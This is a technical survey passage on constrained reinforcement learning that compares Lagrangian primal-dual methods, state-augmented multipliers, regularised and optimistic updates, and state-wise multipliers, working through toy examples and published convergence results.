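In the paper's example, an agent moves between three places. From the middle, it must go left or right, and from either side it can stay or return to the middle. It should spend at least a third of its time on each side and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Each side's time requirement has its own multiplier, and the best policy for given multipliers depends on their values. If both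 are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the middle and can neglect one side completely. If the larger one is above 1, the best policy stays forever on the side with that multiplier. If both equal 1, all policies are equally good.

Longer training does not fix this, as it would if the method were only converging slowly. In the natural gradient run where λ cycles between 0 and about 2, p is close to 1 for about 40% of updates and close to 0 for most of the rest. Stopping at a random moment therefore gives about a 40% chance of a policy far over the limit, whether training has run for ten thousand updates or a million.

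Proportional control and quadratic penalties can settle at p = 0.4 because they make the weight on cost depend on the current policy's cost. Regularization and optimistic updates also aim to produce a single good final policy.

### Deploying a mixture

A user could instead deploy the mixture policy that the theorem covers, but this requires storing every policy from training. At four bytes per parameter, 10,000 copies of a network with a million parameters take about 40 gigabytes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call storing the whole sequence impractical, and note that finding one set of parameters that reproduces the average is also difficult.

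Averaging the policies' action probabilities is not a valid substitute for mixing the policies. In the two-room example, averaging turned two policies with zero cost into one with a cost of ¼, while a mixture of the two would still have zero cost. Drawing a new policy in each room would have the same effect as averaging, so the agent has to keep the policy it draws for at least a whole episode. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) notes more generally that the averaged policy need not approach the optimum even when the mixture does.

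That paper draws a new policy at the start of each episode, as does *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) when it executes its mixture. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning* (2024) instead defines a mixture as a policy drawn once and followed for all later steps. The expected cost is the same either way, but redrawing brings the average cost over many episodes close to that expectation, while a single draw can leave the user with a policy that violates the constraint.

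Suppose that 40% of the stored policies always take A and the rest never do. If the agent draws a new policy for each episode, its average cost over 1,000 episodes is about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.015. If it draws one policy for the whole deployment, there is a 40% chance that it breaks the limit in every episode it runs. If a manufacturer ships 1,000 robots and draws one policy for each, the fleet meets the limit on average, but about 400 of the robots always break it. Lu and colleagues call this undesirable for safety-critical uses, because any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraint significantly.

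Drawing a policy for each episode still leaves large differences in cost between episodes. Suppose an episode consists of 100 choices between A and B, with a cost limit of 40. The mixture has a cost of 100 in 40% of episodes and zero in the others. A single policy that takes A with probability 0.4 at each choice has the same average cost, 40, so both are feasible in expectation, but the single policy's cost has a standard deviation of only about 5.

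### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the switching between policies but replace the stored collection with one policy that takes λ as an input. Their method, state-augmented constrained reinforcement learning, separates training from multiplier updates. Training has three steps:

1. Draw a state s and a multiplier λ from a chosen range.
2. Define the reward as r − λ(c − d), with λ held fixed.
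3. Use any reinforcement learning algorithm to train a policy π(a|s, λ) on this reward, across the whole range of λ.

The result is a policy that should know the best behaviour for every λ. The multiplier updates take place only after training, while the agent is working:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Run the policy with the current λ for an epoch of T₀ steps.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ × (average cost in the epoch − d)).
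4. Return to step 2, for as long as the agent operates.

The next λ depends only on the current λ and what happened during the epoch, so the pair (s, λ) is the state of an ordinary decision process in which λ summarizes past violations.

In the one-state example, a perfectly trained policy takes A when λ is below 1 and B when it is above. With T₀ = 1 and η_λ = 0.1, each A raises λ by 0.06 and each B lowers it by 0.04. The agent first takes A 17 times in a row, which brings λ to 1.02. From then on, λ stays between 0.96 and 1.06, and the agent takes A in two of every five steps. A makes up 50% of the first 100 choices, 41% of the first 1,000 and 40.1% of the first 10,000, so its share approaches the correct 40% even though no policy along the way has p = 0.4.

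This doesn't require perfect training. If the policy switched from A to B at λ = 1.3 instead of 1, λ would stay near 1.3 and the agent would still take A 40% of the time. But if the policy chose A at every λ in the training range, λ would rise out of that range, where the policy's behaviour is unpredictable.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns long-run averages per time step. It says that, with probability 1, the average cost of the agent's actual run ends up at or below d. The expected average reward is at least

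J_r(π*) − η_λB²/2,

where J_r(π*) is here the best average reward within the limit and B bounds the size of c − d at each step. In the one-state example B is 0.6, so at η_λ = 0.1 the agent loses at most 0.018 of the best reward, 0.4. With m constraints that are each bounded by B, the proof needs mB² in place of B².

The cost part holds because the multiplier accumulates past excess cost, so the total excess summed over epochs is at most λ/η_λ. Strict feasibility keeps λ bounded, because the best policy for a large λ has costs below the limits. The average excess therefore shrinks towards zero. For the reward part, each policy's Lagrangian value is D(λ), which is at least the best feasible reward. The squared-multiplier argument from the average-policy theorem then bounds how much of that value can come from the constraint term rather than from reward.

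This guarantee is stronger than that of drawing one policy from a mixture at the start, because each agent meets the limit itself, but it holds only in the long run. At η_λ = 0.01, the agent in the example would start by choosing A 167 times in a row.

The theorem assumes that the policy maximises the Lagrangian exactly for each λ, which a trained network does only approximately. It also assumes that the cost measured in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. That is rarely true of a short epoch, which starts wherever the previous one ended. A second version of the theorem allows a small bias if epochs are long enough and the dual function rises fast enough away from λ*, but its reward bound is slightly weaker.

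Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, prove a bound for finite runs. They put the accumulated violation z into the state instead of λ, and give the agent the reward

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z + c − d).

Φ is zero for negative z, then quadratic, then linear. Its slope serves as λ, rising with the accumulated violation up to a cap. The reward function stays fixed during learning, and the agent can plan for how its actions affect z. With high probability, both the lost reward and the total violation after T steps grow no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation therefore shrinks as 1/√T, although costs below the limit still offset costs above it. The algorithm needs finitely many states and actions, known reward and cost functions, and a known margin for strict feasibility.

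### The comparison with a primal-dual baseline

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran both approaches on their three-place problem. They ran the state-augmented policy for 1,000 rollouts of 10 steps, with η_λ = 0.5. In rollout 989, the multiplier for one side passed 1, and the policy immediately switched from always leaving that side to always staying there. Averaged over all rollouts, the policy spent a third of its time on that side, though it did not do so in any of the last 20 rollouts.

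The primal-dual baseline ran for 400,000 rollouts, with η_λ = 0.0025 and a policy step size of 0.025. It also kept switching between extreme policies and met the requirements on average. But its multiplier passed 1 at around rollout 382,000, and the policy did not switch until around rollout 390,000. The baseline has to relearn the best behaviour each time λ crosses 1, and violations accumulate while it does. The two rollout counts can't be used to compare training speed, because the 1,000 rollouts cover only execution, while the baseline was still learning. The experiment does show that the baseline's final policy was still not a solution after 400,000 rollouts.

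In a second task, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area. After a million training iterations, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. The task was fairly easy, since the requirements took up only half of the agent's time and it had no other reward to earn. But each epoch lasted a single step, far too short for an unbiased estimate, so the method worked even though the conditions of its theorem weren't met.

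### Adjusting λ after training

*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024) and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied the method to teams of agents, which divide up tasks by following multipliers that change during deployment. The second paper avoids standard primal-dual training because of the tie at the optimal multipliers. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) trains one policy for many wireless network layouts and multiplier values, so only the multipliers need to be updated online.

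A simpler option is to let the user set λ. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates one trained model at a range of fixed multipliers and records the reward and cost at each. This shows trade-offs without retraining, but only those that some fixed λ selects. In the one-state example, sweeping λ would find only p = 1 and p = 0.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply a multiplier to a policy that never saw one in training. The policy is a Transformer with frozen weights that adapts to a new task by reading its own history of actions, rewards and costs. A small additional output predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. During deployment, the method, A-Lag, changes the action probabilities to

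π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) e^(−λĉ(a)).

After each episode, λ rises or falls in proportion to that episode's cost minus the budget, within fixed bounds. If the frozen policy takes A half the time in the one-state example, λ = 0.41 lowers the probability of A to 40%. The probabilities change smoothly with λ rather than jumping between extremes. But the formula ignores reward, and ĉ covers only the next step, so an action that leads to high costs later can look safe. Kwon and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee the agent will stay within its budget.

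In experiments with three seeds per environment, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD, a similar Transformer without the multiplier, in all five environments, but earned less final reward in four. On the Ant robot, A-Lag exceeded the budget half as often as Safe AD (18% of episodes compared with 36%) but by about twice as much (12 units compared with 6), so the average excess per episode was about the same. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded the budget more often (16% of episodes compared with 12%) but by less each time.

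Holding λ at zero in the same A-Lag model isolates the effect of the multiplier. Adjusting λ lowered the violation rate in all five environments. On Ant, however, the rate fell only from 21% to 18%, so most of the difference between A-Lag and Safe AD on Ant came from something else. Adjusting λ also raised Ant's average excess from 1.6 to 2.2. Deployments lasted 10 to 50 episodes, which leaves little time for a multiplier that starts at zero to settle.

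### Limits on single episodes

All the multiplier updates described so far target the average cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. In the episodes with 100 choices, even the ideal policy with p = 0.4 exceeds a cost of 40 about 46% of the time.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, argue for tracking the remaining budget instead of a multiplier. The budget z starts at d in every episode, and each step changes it by

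z ← (z − c)/γ.

The policy takes z as an input, and a large penalty replaces the reward once z falls below zero. In the undiscounted 100-choice episodes, such a policy can take A 40 times and then only B. It earns the same 40 units of reward as the randomising policy and never exceeds the limit.

The stricter goal can also reduce reward. If an episode is a single choice with d = 0.4, taking A breaks the limit, so the only acceptable policy never takes A and earns nothing. Limiting the cost of every episode is therefore a different problem from limiting the average cost, and the right choice depends on what the cost represents.

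Sootla and colleagues added the remaining budget to several standard algorithms. On a pendulum task, none of the test runs exceeded the budget, while some runs of the Lagrangian versions did. On a double pendulum, a Lagrangian method met its average limit with high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others. PID control made training steadier, but the final policies were about as safe as those from the plain multiplier update, which makes sense because both methods constrain the average.

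On the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few runs still exceeded the budget, and the average reward was lower than with the Lagrangian method. The penalty has to be finite in practice, so training does not strictly enforce the budget. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violating runs on the double pendulum, but at 10,000 and above the number rose again, probably because of numerical problems.

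An agent can also rule out actions instead of penalising them. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget to remove unsafe actions in policies trained on recorded data. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) studies mobile networks where each base station has an energy budget and each phone has a limit on how often it can switch stations. Its method blocks any action that would exceed a budget, because penalties alone do not guarantee the limits. Learned penalty weights then control how the budget is spread over time. When these weights start low and rise within each episode, tight budgets can run down before the weights are high enough to slow consumption, much like the 17 choices of A at the start of the one-state run.

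When the budget varies between runs, a policy can also satisfy a single average constraint while exceeding the limit in some runs. Suppose the limit in the one-state example is 0.2 in half the runs and 0.6 in the other half. Choosing p = 0.4 every time meets the average limit of 0.4 but exceeds the limit in every run where it is 0.2. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a separate multiplier for each training budget. It trains language-model agents that read their total and remaining budget of tokens, tool calls or steps at every turn.

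Among the eleven training objectives compared, one that combined these multipliers with a penalty on the size of the overspend came closest, on average, to the best success rate at each budget, so adapting the multiplier helped with the trade-off between success and spending. A fixed reward of −1 for any overspending generally kept agents within budget most reliably.

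## Convergence of the final policy

A policy that takes the multiplier λ as input keeps switching between behaviours while it runs. Most users would rather deploy one fixed policy, and since 2021 researchers have proved that several modified primal-dual methods converge to one. Some methods add terms to the Lagrangian that make its solution unique. Others correct each step using the latest change in the gradient, and others improve the policy more thoroughly before each change to λ.

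### An entropy bonus and a decaying multiplier

Entropy measures how random a policy's choices are. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the Lagrangian of the one-state example becomes

p − λ(p − 0.4) + τ[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)],

and the best policy for a given λ is p = 1/(1 + e^(−(1−λ)/τ)). At τ = 0.1, the best p falls smoothly from 0.73 at λ = 0.9 to 0.27 at λ = 1.1, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. It equals 0.4 at λ = 1 + 0.405τ, or about 1.04. At that multiplier, every other p gives a lower value, so the bonus removes the tie.

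*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* introduces a method called RPG-PD, which regularises the multiplier as well. The policy maximises, and the multiplier minimises,

J_r − λ(J_c − d) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2),

where H is the policy's discounted entropy. The multiplier update becomes

λ ← (1 − η_λτ)λ + η_λ(J_c − d),

confined to a fixed interval, so λ decays unless violations sustain it. The policy takes a natural gradient step. With p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) in the one-state example, that step adds η_θ(1 − λ − τθ) to θ, so θ decays too. Both decay terms act as friction.

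The regularization terms also move the solution. A positive λ stays constant only when J_c − d = τλ, so the cost settles above the limit d. The example settles at p = 0.5 and λ = 1 when τ = 0.1, and would settle at p = 0.41 when τ = 0.01. A smaller τ therefore brings the cost closer to the limit, but it also reduces the damping. With both step sizes at 0.1 and simultaneous updates, the distance to the solution halves about every 79 updates at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, the same step sizes fail to converge because the outward drift of simultaneous updates outweighs the damping. Reducing the step sizes to 0.01 restores convergence, but the distance then takes about 8,000 updates to halve.

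The convergence theorem has the same trade-off. Its bound on the distance to the regularised solution has one term that shrinks as e^(−ητt) after t updates and another proportional to η/τ, where η is the common step size. For a final error of ε in reward and cost, the paper sets τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴. Convergence then takes about 1/(ητ), or 1/ε⁶, updates, so reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many updates. The proof covers one constraint and keeps every action's probability above a small floor, because the entropy term is otherwise unbounded.

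Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, regularise the same two variables but drop the floor. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps and allow several constraints. To bound each violation separately, they let the multipliers be as large as λ_max, which is proportional to 1/ε. The bound contains one term proportional to τλ_max and another proportional to 1/λ_max. Setting τ proportional to ε² makes both terms proportional to ε, but the number of updates rises to about 1/ε¹⁰.

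They also prove the first bound on hard violation, in which safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones, for a primal-dual algorithm that learns an unknown environment efficiently. Total violation over K episodes grows no faster than K^0.93, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average violation per episode therefore shrinks, but halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

The simulations look much better than that. On a random problem with five states and five actions, the unregularised method kept violating the constraint, while the regularised one settled. Larger step sizes made the oscillations faster, but only regularisation made them smaller. This fits the oscillator picture, in which the relative size of the swings depends on the ratio of the two step sizes, since Müller and colleagues use the same step size for both updates. They chose the settings by experiment because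 the theoretical ones would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

### Regularising only the multiplier

*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) presents C-PG, a framework that omits the entropy bonus but keeps a quadratic term (ω/2)λ². For a given policy, the best multiplier is then max(0, J_c − d)/ω. Substituting it back gives the pure quadratic penalty with σ = 1/ω, so the constraint stays violated by about ωλ*.

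For exact gradients, the theorem sets the multiplier's step size to 1/ω. At that value, the update replaces the old λ with the best multiplier for the new policy, so the algorithm is gradient ascent on the quadratic penalty. With sampled gradients, the multiplier's step size is much smaller, so λ averages out some of the noise.

The proof relies on gradient domination, which in its basic form says that

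size of the gradient of L ≥ α × (best value of L − current value) − β,

for some α > 0 and β ≥ 0 and for every policy and multiplier in range. With β = 0, the gradient can vanish only at a best policy. In the one-state example with λ below 1, the gradient in θ is exactly p times the gap in value. No positive α works for every θ, because p can be arbitrarily close to 0. Keeping θ between −5 and 5 allows α = 0.0067, and the convergence bound gets worse as α shrinks.

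Montenegro and colleagues obtain a rate of about 1/ε² with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with sampled ones. Under a stronger form of gradient domination, these improve to 1/ε and 1/ε⁴. C-PG handles several constraints, as well as continuous states and actions, and the rates do not depend on the number of states. It can also constrain risk measures instead of expected cost, but the convergence guarantee does not generally extend to them. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same regularised updates.

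C-PG updates the policy before the multiplier λ, so it needs fresh data from the new policy to measure the violation. In practice, it uses half of each batch for each of the two updates. PPO-Lagrangian updates λ first, so it doesn't need fresh data between the updates.

### What regularization costs

An entropy bonus can lower the total reward by at most τ log|A|/(1−γ), where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is 69τ, so a τ of about 0.014 or less keeps the loss below 1% of the largest possible reward. The actual loss is often smaller. In the one-state example, a bonus without the quadratic term does not lower the reward at all, because the limit already fixes p at 0.4.

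The quadratic term causes constraint violation rather than a loss of reward, and a tighter limit can offset this. With τ = 0.1 in both terms, the one-state policy settles at p = 0.4 when trained with a limit of 0.296. The papers on RPG-PD and C-PG both suggest tightening the limit, but the right amount depends on λ*.

### Correcting each step by the change in the gradient

Optimistic methods leave the Lagrangian alone, so they add no bias. They replace the current gradient g_k with

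2g_k − g_{k−1} = g_k + (g_k − g_{k−1}),

which amounts to a guess that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. The multiplier update becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(2J_c(π_k) − J_c(π_{k−1}) − d)).

This is PI control with K_P = K_I = η_λ. The policy update uses the same correction.

In the one-state example with both step sizes at 0.1 and simultaneous updates, the plain method's swing grows by 0.5% per update. The optimistic method's swing shrinks by 0.5% per update, so it halves about every 137 updates.

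Moskovitz and colleagues prove that for some problems the policy and multiplier updates must both be optimistic. In the example, if only the multiplier's update is optimistic, the correction cancels the outward drift, but the swings stay almost the same size. PI control works with an ordinary policy update because its K_P is much larger (2 instead of 0.1 in the example).

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that their method, ReLOAD, converges when it updates the occupancy measure directly, but the proof gives no rate for constrained decision problems. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* points out that this version takes more computation than solving the linear programme outright. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for the version that updates a policy.

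OPG-PD, the optimistic counterpart of RPG-PD, updates the policy directly, and its error shrinks by a constant factor per update, so it reaches accuracy ε in about log(1/ε) updates. The proof assumes that all optimal policies visit each state with the same frequency as one another and that runs can start in any state. The factor can be extremely close to 1. If the starting state is chosen uniformly, having ten times as many states makes the guaranteed convergence at least 10,000 times slower, even when the other constants stay the same.

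In a small test where every method used a step size of 0.1, OPG-PD hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward among the methods that met the constraint. RPG-PD, with τ = 0.08, oscillated at first and ended with slightly lower reward. The natural policy gradient method without regularization ended up violating the constraint. PID control met the constraint but earned far less reward, which may be due to its tuning.

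ReLOAD has the more demanding experiments. With neural networks, each batch contains different states, so subtracting the last batch's gradient would also include the effect of the change in states. ReLOAD instead keeps a copy of the previous critic and evaluates both critics on the current batch. It also limits how far the policy can move per update. A version without this limit failed to converge on the two-state problem. Another version, which reused the previous gradient, did nearly as well as ReLOAD on that problem but worked much less well on larger tasks.

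In the game Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls. Each step in the three leftmost columns incurred a cost of 0.2, and the cost limit was 1. The ordinary Lagrangian agent alternated between lingering on the left and ignoring balls that fell there. The ReLOAD agent waited to the right of those columns until the last moment, then moved left to catch the ball.

Moskovitz and colleagues also assembled five simulated robot tasks with limits chosen to cause oscillation. ReLOAD had the highest final score on all five, ahead of the plain Lagrangian method, PID control, and an agent trained with λ fixed at the average value learned in earlier runs. In the walker task with a height limit, the ReLOAD agent learned to walk on its knees.

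The score was reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so a policy that violates the constraint can score as well as one that satisfies it. In the one-state example with a weight of λ* = 1, always choosing A scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the same as the correct policy. The training curves and learned behaviour are therefore better evidence than the scores that ReLOAD satisfies constraints.

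### Solving for the policy before changing the multiplier

With an entropy bonus, dual descent, which finds the best policy before each change to λ, no longer jumps between extremes. In the one-state example with τ = 0.1, η_λ = 0.4 and no quadratic term, λ goes from 0 through 0.24, 0.48, 0.72 and 0.94 to 1.04. The policy for λ = 1.04 has p = 0.407, and one more update brings p to 0.400.

A smaller τ makes this harder, because the best policy becomes more sensitive to λ. Near the solution, p changes by 0.24/τ per unit of λ. At τ = 0.01, lowering λ by 0.01 raises p from 0.4 to about 0.64, so the final λ has to be very accurate.

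The accelerated dual descent method of *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* deploys the best policy for the last λ, so it needs no mixture of policies. Lu and colleagues count about 1/ε² policy gradient evaluations in total for the original problem, including those in the inner loop.

The augmented Lagrangian method of May 2026, by the same four authors, works without an entropy bonus because its quadratic penalty is enough to single out the right policy. In round t it maximises the augmented Lagrangian to within an error proportional to 1/t², then updates λ. Reaching accuracy ε takes about T = 1/ε² rounds. The inner solver takes about t² steps in round t, so the total over T rounds is about T³ steps, or 1/ε⁶.

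The inner solver recomputes the effective multiplier at every policy step, then moves each state's action probabilities towards actions with higher penalised values.

### One policy step at a time

The October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues removes the inner loop. Each round takes one policy step and one multiplier step:

π(a|s) ← e^(Q(s,a)/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1,

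λ ← (1 − η_λμ)λ + η_λ(J_c − d), confined to a fixed interval.

Here Q(s, a) is the total of r − λc, plus later entropy bonuses, from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, and μ is the weight of the quadratic term. After the last round, about log(1/ε) more policy steps with λ held fixed produce the policy to deploy.

With only one step per round, the policy lags behind the best policy for the current λ. The proof tracks this lag, which combines the errors in action values and in log-probabilities. With one constraint,

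new lag ≤ (1 + γ)/2 × (old lag + 2 × change in λ/(1−γ)²).

At γ = 0.99, each policy step removes at least 0.5% of the lag, but a change in the multiplier λ can increase the lag by 20,000 times the size of that change. If λ changes by the same amount every round, the bound on the lag settles at about four million times that amount, so λ has to change very slowly.

The rate follows from how slowly it has to move. With τ and μ both proportional to ε, and ignoring constants:

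1. The best policy shifts by up to 1/τ per unit of λ. For a cost error of ε, λ must be within ε² of its target.
2. A constant error of δ in the violation that drives λ shifts λ by about δ/μ, so δ must be at most ε³.
3. The lag is proportional to η_λ and causes an error of about η_λ/τ in the violation, so η_λ must be at most ε⁴.
4. The multiplier needs about 1/(η_λμ) rounds to settle, which is 1/ε⁵.

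A good starting policy improves the rate. Close to the best policy, a policy step roughly squares the remaining error instead of removing a fixed share of it. The error in the violation is then about (η_λ/τ)², so η_λ can be as large as ε^2.5 and the total falls to 1/ε^3.5. About log(1/ε) policy steps at the initial λ can find such a starting policy. Squaring helps only when the error is already small, and at γ = 0.99 this requires the log-probability of every action to be within about 0.01 of its value under the best policy.

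With K policy steps per round, the exponent of 1/ε is 2 + 3/2^K, which is 2.75 for two steps and about 2.4 for three. Dual descent, which solves each policy problem almost fully, has a rate of 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, rates of 1/ε⁵, 1/ε^3.5 and 1/ε² mean 10 billion, 10 million and 10,000 policy steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Lu and colleagues compared their augmented Lagrangian method with that of Müller and colleagues, the one-step method, RPG-PD, ReLOAD and accelerated dual descent, on problems with 21 and 25 states. They tuned every method and kept only settings whose final constraint violation was at most 0.001. Their method converged fastest and did not oscillate.

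The tests used step sizes far outside the range the theorem covers. In the 25-state problem, with γ = 0.9 and τ = μ = 0.0001, the theorem allows a multiplier step size of at most 0.0000002, but the smallest tested was 0.0001. Another test is nearly the same as the one-state example with a limit of 0.3. A single policy step solves that problem exactly for each λ, so the result shows that the regularised multiplier settles but does not test the tracking argument.

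### Rates and the coverage assumption

As in the work of Lu and colleagues, the table gives the number of policy gradient evaluations for tabular policies with exact values, omitting logarithmic factors. "Coverage" means that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

| Method | Evaluations for error ε | Constraints | Coverage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | One | Disputed | Floor on action probabilities |
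| OPG-PD | log(1/ε) | One | Yes | Unique optimal state visits; constants may be unbounded |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | Several | No | Fixed number of steps |
| C-PG | 1/ε² | Several | Yes | Gradient domination; constants may be unbounded |
| ReLOAD | No rate given | Several | No | Updates occupancy measures |
| Accelerated dual descent | 1/ε² | Several | Yes | Inner loop |
| Augmented Lagrangian (May 2026) | 1/ε⁶ | Several | Yes | Inner loop |
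| Dual descent (October 2026) | 1/ε² | Several | No | Inner loop |
| One policy step (October 2026) | 1/ε⁵ | Several | No | None beyond strict feasibility |
| One policy step, good start | 1/ε^3.5 | Several | No | Accurate first policy |

Coverage matters because an ordinary policy gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it. In the two-room example, every run starts in the first room. If p1 = 0, the agent never enters the second room, so the gradient for p2 is zero no matter how bad the choice there is. If some runs started in the second room, the gradient would always contain some information about that room.

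Many tasks violate this assumption. A robot, for example, usually starts from a few fixed positions. Even where the assumption holds, the bound can be weak. The number of steps needed in the inner loop of the augmented Lagrangian method grows at least as fast as 1/ρ_min², where ρ_min is the probability of the least likely starting state. With a million equally likely starting states, this factor is 10¹².

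The paper that introduced RPG-PD states that the method does not need a starting distribution with coverage, but Lu and colleagues list coverage as a requirement for the tabular version.

Lu and colleagues avoid the assumption by updating the action probabilities in every state, whether or not the agent visits it. This requires accurate action values in every state, and an agent that learns from its own experience would still have to explore to obtain them.

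### From tables to neural networks

Several of the proofs extend to log-linear policies, in which action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. The features must then represent action values very accurately. RPG-PD requires a mean squared error of about ε⁸, and the October 2026 method requires a largest error of about ε⁴. These conditions are similar in scale because a mean squared error of ε⁸ corresponds to a typical error of ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, both conditions require errors of about 0.0001, up to constants.

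The October 2026 method also fits action values on a fixed set of state-action pairs, chosen using only the features, so it doesn't rely on the current policy to visit the right states. With 100 features, about 5,000 pairs are enough. But the algorithm must evaluate the policy starting from each of those pairs, which usually requires a simulator.

C-PG's theorem covers broader policy classes if they satisfy gradient domination. The usual way to establish gradient domination for large problems is to assume that the Fisher information matrix is safely invertible, meaning that every change to the parameters noticeably changes the action probabilities. Lu and colleagues note that this assumption fails for log-linear policies. It also fails for any neural network with redundant parameters.

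None of these theorems establishes convergence for the neural policies that practitioners train. The evidence for those policies is experimental, and includes the ReLOAD results and tests in the May 2026 paper on robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In those tests, the paper's augmented Lagrangian combined with PPO performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds the cost limit into each policy step. The convergence guarantee therefore gave no clear practical advantage over PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such guarantee.

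## Multipliers that depend on the state

A policy can meet its cost limit and still be dangerous from some starting states, because J_c averages over all of them. Suppose half of the runs in the one-state example start on the left, where action A gives reward 1, and half start on the right, where it gives reward 0.5. A has a cost of 1 on both sides, and B has zero reward and zero cost. With an average limit of 0.4, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.8 on the left and never on the right. Its average cost is 0.4, but runs that start on the left have an expected cost of 0.8, twice the limit. If the limit must hold on each side separately, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.4 on both, which lowers the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.3.

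### A constraint for every state

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single cost constraint with one for each starting state from which some policy can comply. Each constraint is V_c(s) ≤ d, where V_c(s) is the policy's expected total cost from state s and d is the limit.

The constraints must leave out infeasible states, from which no policy can comply, because a constraint at such a state would leave the whole problem without a solution. For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts 30 metres from an obstacle in its lane, braking cannot prevent a crash.

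Each constraint gets its own multiplier λ(s), and the Lagrangian becomes

E[ V_r(s) − λ(s)(V_c(s) − d) ],

averaged over starting states. With continuous states there are infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network, the multiplier network, takes the state as input and outputs λ(s).

V_c(s) is still an average over runs, so a single run from s can exceed the limit. A stricter requirement is that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Let h(s) be positive exactly when s is unsafe, for example the required distance to an obstacle minus the actual distance. A feasibility function F(s) reduces this requirement to one number per state, with F(s) ≤ 0 exactly when the policy, starting from s, keeps h at or below zero forever. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) also requires F to satisfy a one-step recursion that shrinks errors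 by a factor of γ, so that a critic can learn it.

The cost value function is the standard example. With a cost of 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere,

F(s) = Σ_t γ^t c(s_t), which satisfies F(s) = c(s) + γF(s′).

The sum is zero only if no future state is unsafe. If the agent spends a single step in an unsafe state 20 steps from now, F is 0.82 at γ = 0.99.

### What the size of λ(s) means

Complementary slackness now holds at each state: λ*(s)(V_c(s) − d) = 0. Ma and colleagues therefore interpret the multiplier as a sign of how safe a state is.

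| λ(s) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Zero | The policy is within the limit with room to spare |
| Positive and finite | The policy is exactly at the limit |
| Growing without bound | No policy can comply |

In the two-sided example, λ* is 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. If we add a state where both actions cost 1, the violation there is 0.6 under any policy, so with η_λ = 0.1 that state's multiplier rises by 0.06 at every update until training ends.

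A program needs a threshold above which it treats λ(s) as infinite. Ma and colleagues use the ratio of the average size of the reward gradient to that of the cost gradient, and set the threshold to 2 in their Safety Gym tasks. A finite threshold can confuse a state where safety requires giving up a lot of reward with one where safety is impossible. If action A on the left gave a reward of 3 instead of 1, λ* would be 3, and a threshold of 2 would mark the state as infeasible even though the agent could always choose B.

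If the limit on the cost value function is exactly zero, λ(s) can never fall, so any overestimate by the cost critic raises it permanently, even at safe states. This makes the multiplier even harder to interpret. The experiments in the May 2026 paper instead use the limit F(s) ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. This weakens the guarantee, because at γ = 0.99 it permits a single unsafe step if that step is at least 230 steps away.

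### Feasible Actor-Critic

Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) is SAC-Lagrangian with a multiplier network λ_w(s), with weights w, in place of the single λ. The network follows

w ← w + η_λ E[ (Q_c(s, a) − d) ∇_w λ_w(s) ],

where the states come from the replay buffer. The update pushes λ up at states over the limit and down at states below it.

Ma and colleagues found that these updates converged poorly on their own. In the Safety Gym tasks, they updated the policy at every fourth gradient step and the multiplier network at every twelfth. They also waited to train the multiplier network until the cost was close to its limit, so that λ would not build up while the untrained policy was still far over the limit.

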